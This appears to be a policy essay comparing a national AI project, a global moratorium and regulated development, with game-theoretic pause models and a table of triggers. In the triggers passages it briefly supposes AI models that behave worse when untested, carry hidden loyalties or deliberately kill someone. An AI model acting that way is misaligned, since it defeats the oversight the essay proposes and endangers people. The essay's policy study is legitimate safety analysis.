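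| GM scores 0.3 instead of 0.5 if alignment is very hard | 38% | 84% | 84% |
| GM scores 0.1 less at every level | 43% | 68% | 84% |
| Losing the race leaves 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 24% | 89% | 67% |
| Easy is three times as likely as moderate | 29% | 88% | 98% |
| Moderate is three times as likely as easy | 18% | Cannot beat it | 68% |

The result depends heavily on a project's chance of success when alignment is moderately hard. If that chance is only 0.1 lower, SA cannot beat GM even when it is certain to win. Easier alignment helps SA against GM but hurts it against CD, because several regulated companies could then succeed too. SA has its clearest advantage over CD when alignment is moderately hard, but even a project that wins is then only 0.05 ahead of GM.

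The value assigned to a moratorium matters just as much. If all of GM's scores were 0.1 lower, SA would need a 68 per cent chance of winning rather than 95 per cent. Those scores depend on the most doubtful assumption in the comparison, that a moratorium would hold.

### Whether a moratorium can hold

Let a be the chance that an attempted moratorium holds, and f the chance of a good outcome if it fails. At an h of 20 per cent, the attempt has a 0.56a + f(1 − a) chance of a good outcome. To beat CD, a has to exceed 85 per cent if f is 0.3, but only 33 per cent if f is 0.5. A government therefore needs to know how likely a moratorium is to fail and how likely a good outcome would be if it did.

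Even supporters of a halt do not think it likely. *AI 2040* proposes a verified deal in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. A co-author told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development under the plan would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. According to Timewell, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of the plan being carried out at 3 to 15 per cent, and the chance of a full-speed race at 25 to 50 per cent. These forecasts include the possibility that governments never try, so a serious attempt by both presidents would have better odds.

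Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict research that advances frontier AI, while people could keep using today's safe applications. The coalition would start with transparency measures, because the political will for a full agreement does not exist yet. Members would respond to a rogue project with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt it by other means. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how well this would work.

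The treaty restricts research because a cap on computing power would not stop progress. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap. Checking what researchers do is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. Both facts help inspectors, but the paper also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, and inspectors could then no longer rely on tracking a small number of experts.

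A joint pause also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later the follower secretly resumed work, the sooner it would catch up. Catching up would take 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

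In Gan's example, each country values the pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. Inspectors catch a cheating country in time with probability q, in which case the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is no better than pausing once q reaches about 32 per cent. As the time available shrinks, inspectors must work harder to reach that figure. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, the amount it gains by pausing instead of racing. The cost passes this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the deal out from the start.

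This is discouraging for a five-year pause, and the standard of inspection is low, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Under Gan's formula, cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that costs more than three times what each country gains from pausing. However, the payoffs are invented, and Gan also finds that verified safety research on both sides could keep the deal going for 25.5 months.

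### When a half-kept moratorium does harm

Martin and colleagues' warning about half-successful moratoriums applies above all when the most careful developers slow down most.

Gan's model supports the warning only in part. The follower gets about 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's advances, and this help runs out as the gap closes. A leader that pauses alone can therefore stay ahead for 12 months, twice its original lead. Pausing for that long cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, nearly as much as a joint pause of the same length, which cuts it to 27 per cent. But some rules that slow the leader late in the process raise the global risk, because the follower can catch up when the models are most dangerous.

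These results assume that the first country to finish makes both countries safe. If each has to get through the danger separately, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 per cent under the first assumption. On Gan's figures, a government that might have to pause alone should do so early and should not count on the pause to protect it from a rival that continues.

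It might also run out of time. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), keeping the monthly risk below a set limit would take 35.5 months of safety research, but the leader can pause for only 12 months.

### Which moves a government can undo

CD is the easiest strategy to leave. Governments can tighten its rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium, or merge the companies they already regulate. Governments could also move from a moratorium to CD, but if chips kept improving while training was paused, lifting the limits might cause a sudden jump in capability. Martin and colleagues call this a hardware overhang. They think a move from GM to SA is infeasible, and that SA is hard to leave in either direction.

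Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, prefer a halt over a national project, but they point out that a project could make a later halt easier. The government would have fewer developers to stop, and it could put the project's staff to work on technology for enforcing the halt. This would help at home, but a rival country's project would still be running. The people in charge of the national project might also have to give up their power.

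The freedom to switch is valuable even in the simple illustration. Suppose a government starts with CD, learns in time whether alignment is very hard, and moves to GM if it is. If h is 20 per cent, its chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. That is better than any of the three strategies on its own, including SA with a certain win. If the switch works only half the time, the chance drops to 0.56, the same as GM alone. The switch could easily fail, because tests on today's models cannot rule out a sudden change in a later one.

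Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. The United States would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safety was impossible.

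By Gan's figures, Lifland's pause could last up to a year, which gives the talks a natural deadline. If the talks failed, the United States could still pursue a national project, since it would not yet have bound itself to a treaty.

### Starting too early or too late

If transformative AI is still 15 years away, a national project speeds up research and alarms rivals, who then have 15 years to respond. Martin and colleagues warn that starting this early could provoke an arms race without securing any advantage. The harm is smaller when transformative AI is close, because the project has less remaining time to cut short.

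A government that starts late may end up with a centralised project before it has working oversight. Suppose it takes two years to set up a board, auditors and inspectors, but only nine months to merge the companies. Suppose also that forecasters expect dangerous AI in three years, give or take a year. To be ready in two years, the earliest date, the government must start on oversight now, but it can wait 15 months to start the merger. It should therefore decide on the two separately, since it may learn during those 15 months that it does not need a merger.

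In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock make the general case for preparing first. (Charlie Bullock is not the Bullock who worked on the strategy comparison.) They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military importance will make some government oversight inevitable, and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate well later.

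In practice, they recommend several modest measures:

- Developers would report safety tests and security measures to a federal agency. Under a rule proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.
- Congress would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law.
- CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would get a firm legal basis and more money. Britain's equivalent has roughly ten times its funding.
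- The government would set security standards for model weights and could recruit a reserve corps of private experts to call on in an emergency.
- Regulators would define which models the rules cover, since they can update a definition faster than legislators can. A vetoed Californian bill from 2024 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its leading system.

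Winter and Bullock argue that this preparation helps whether or not a government eventually centralises. Officials with good information and skilled staff would run a better project. They would also be less likely to rush into one, because they would have other options.

Critics could object that giving regulators more capacity tempts them to use it. The proposed measures are fairly safe in this respect, because they mostly provide information and deliberately leave out wider emergency powers that a president might abuse. But this also limits what they can achieve, because an agency might discover that models were becoming uncontrollable and have no authority to stop the next training run.

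Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, would fill that gap. They want governments to build it before agreeing on whether to use it. Winter and Bullock consider a treaty banning frontier development bad policy, but like Barnett and Scher, they want better security for model weights and better information about what developers are doing. A government can start with those two measures before it chooses between the strategies.

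### Triggers for starting, pausing and abandoning

Martin and colleagues suggest that countries could agree in advance on a moratorium that would begin once AI crosses a set threshold, such as fully automating AI research. A warning event could also trigger it, such as the first time an unaligned AI deliberately kills someone. A centralised project needs triggers too. The percentages in the table below come from the illustration above and would change with its inputs.

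| Test | Start only if | Pause if | Abandon if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | A dangerous capability will spread before defences are ready, and release rules or common limits cannot prevent this | Somebody steals weights or important methods | The capability has spread anyway |
| Alignment | Independent evidence puts the chance of very hard alignment below 20 per cent | Audits miss a serious incident, or models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them | Successive models defeat the safety methods the project depends on |
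| Lead | The chance of winning is above 85 per cent, and the lead is longer than the remaining safety work | New intelligence casts doubt on the lead | The remaining safety work will take longer than the lead |
| Rivals | China has refused or broken equal, inspected limits | China makes a serious offer, or appears to be preparing an attack | China accepts limits that inspectors can check |
| Safe management | Overseers have money, legal powers and a successful shutdown drill behind them | Managers conceal an objection or skip a review | Managers override a binding order to stop |
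| Abuse of power | At least two independent groups can examine the project and halt it | Anyone uses the strongest model without a record, or auditors find a hidden loyalty | Leaders dismiss the auditors or remove another check |

Starting the project should require every condition in the "start" column, but a single condition in either of the other columns should be enough to trigger that column's action, because a government can end a pause much more easily than it can end an arms race. An 85 per cent chance of winning is enough only if a moratorium is not achievable. If one is, the required chance in the illustration is about 95 per cent. Someone outside the project has to judge the last column, because the project's director would otherwise be deciding whether to abolish their own job.

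A pause also needs a rule for ending it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses such a rule for competing companies, in which the leader races until its AI is a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. A national project could adopt the waiting part of this rule and resume if safety research caught up first. If the rival caught up first, the project would have used up its lead, and the government would have to seek an agreement or accept the danger of racing on. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that, for the type of pause it studies, the best choice is either no pause or one that uses the whole lead, so pausing for a few weeks may achieve little.

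Barnett and Scher add two ways a project could fail that are not in the table. Progress could stall because the United States ran out of computing power or because automated research stopped producing improvements. The project could also build a superintelligence but gain no decisive advantage from it, for example because nuclear deterrence still worked. Either failure would remove much of the reason for racing, so a government that saw good evidence of one should abandon the race.

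They also suggest that aiming for a specific strategic capability may be much safer than building superintelligence and then looking for a use for it. The AI could be less capable, and the project would have an end point. A government that wanted AI to secure its networks could stop training once the networks were secure, but one that wanted to stay ahead of every rival would have to keep training as long as any rival did.
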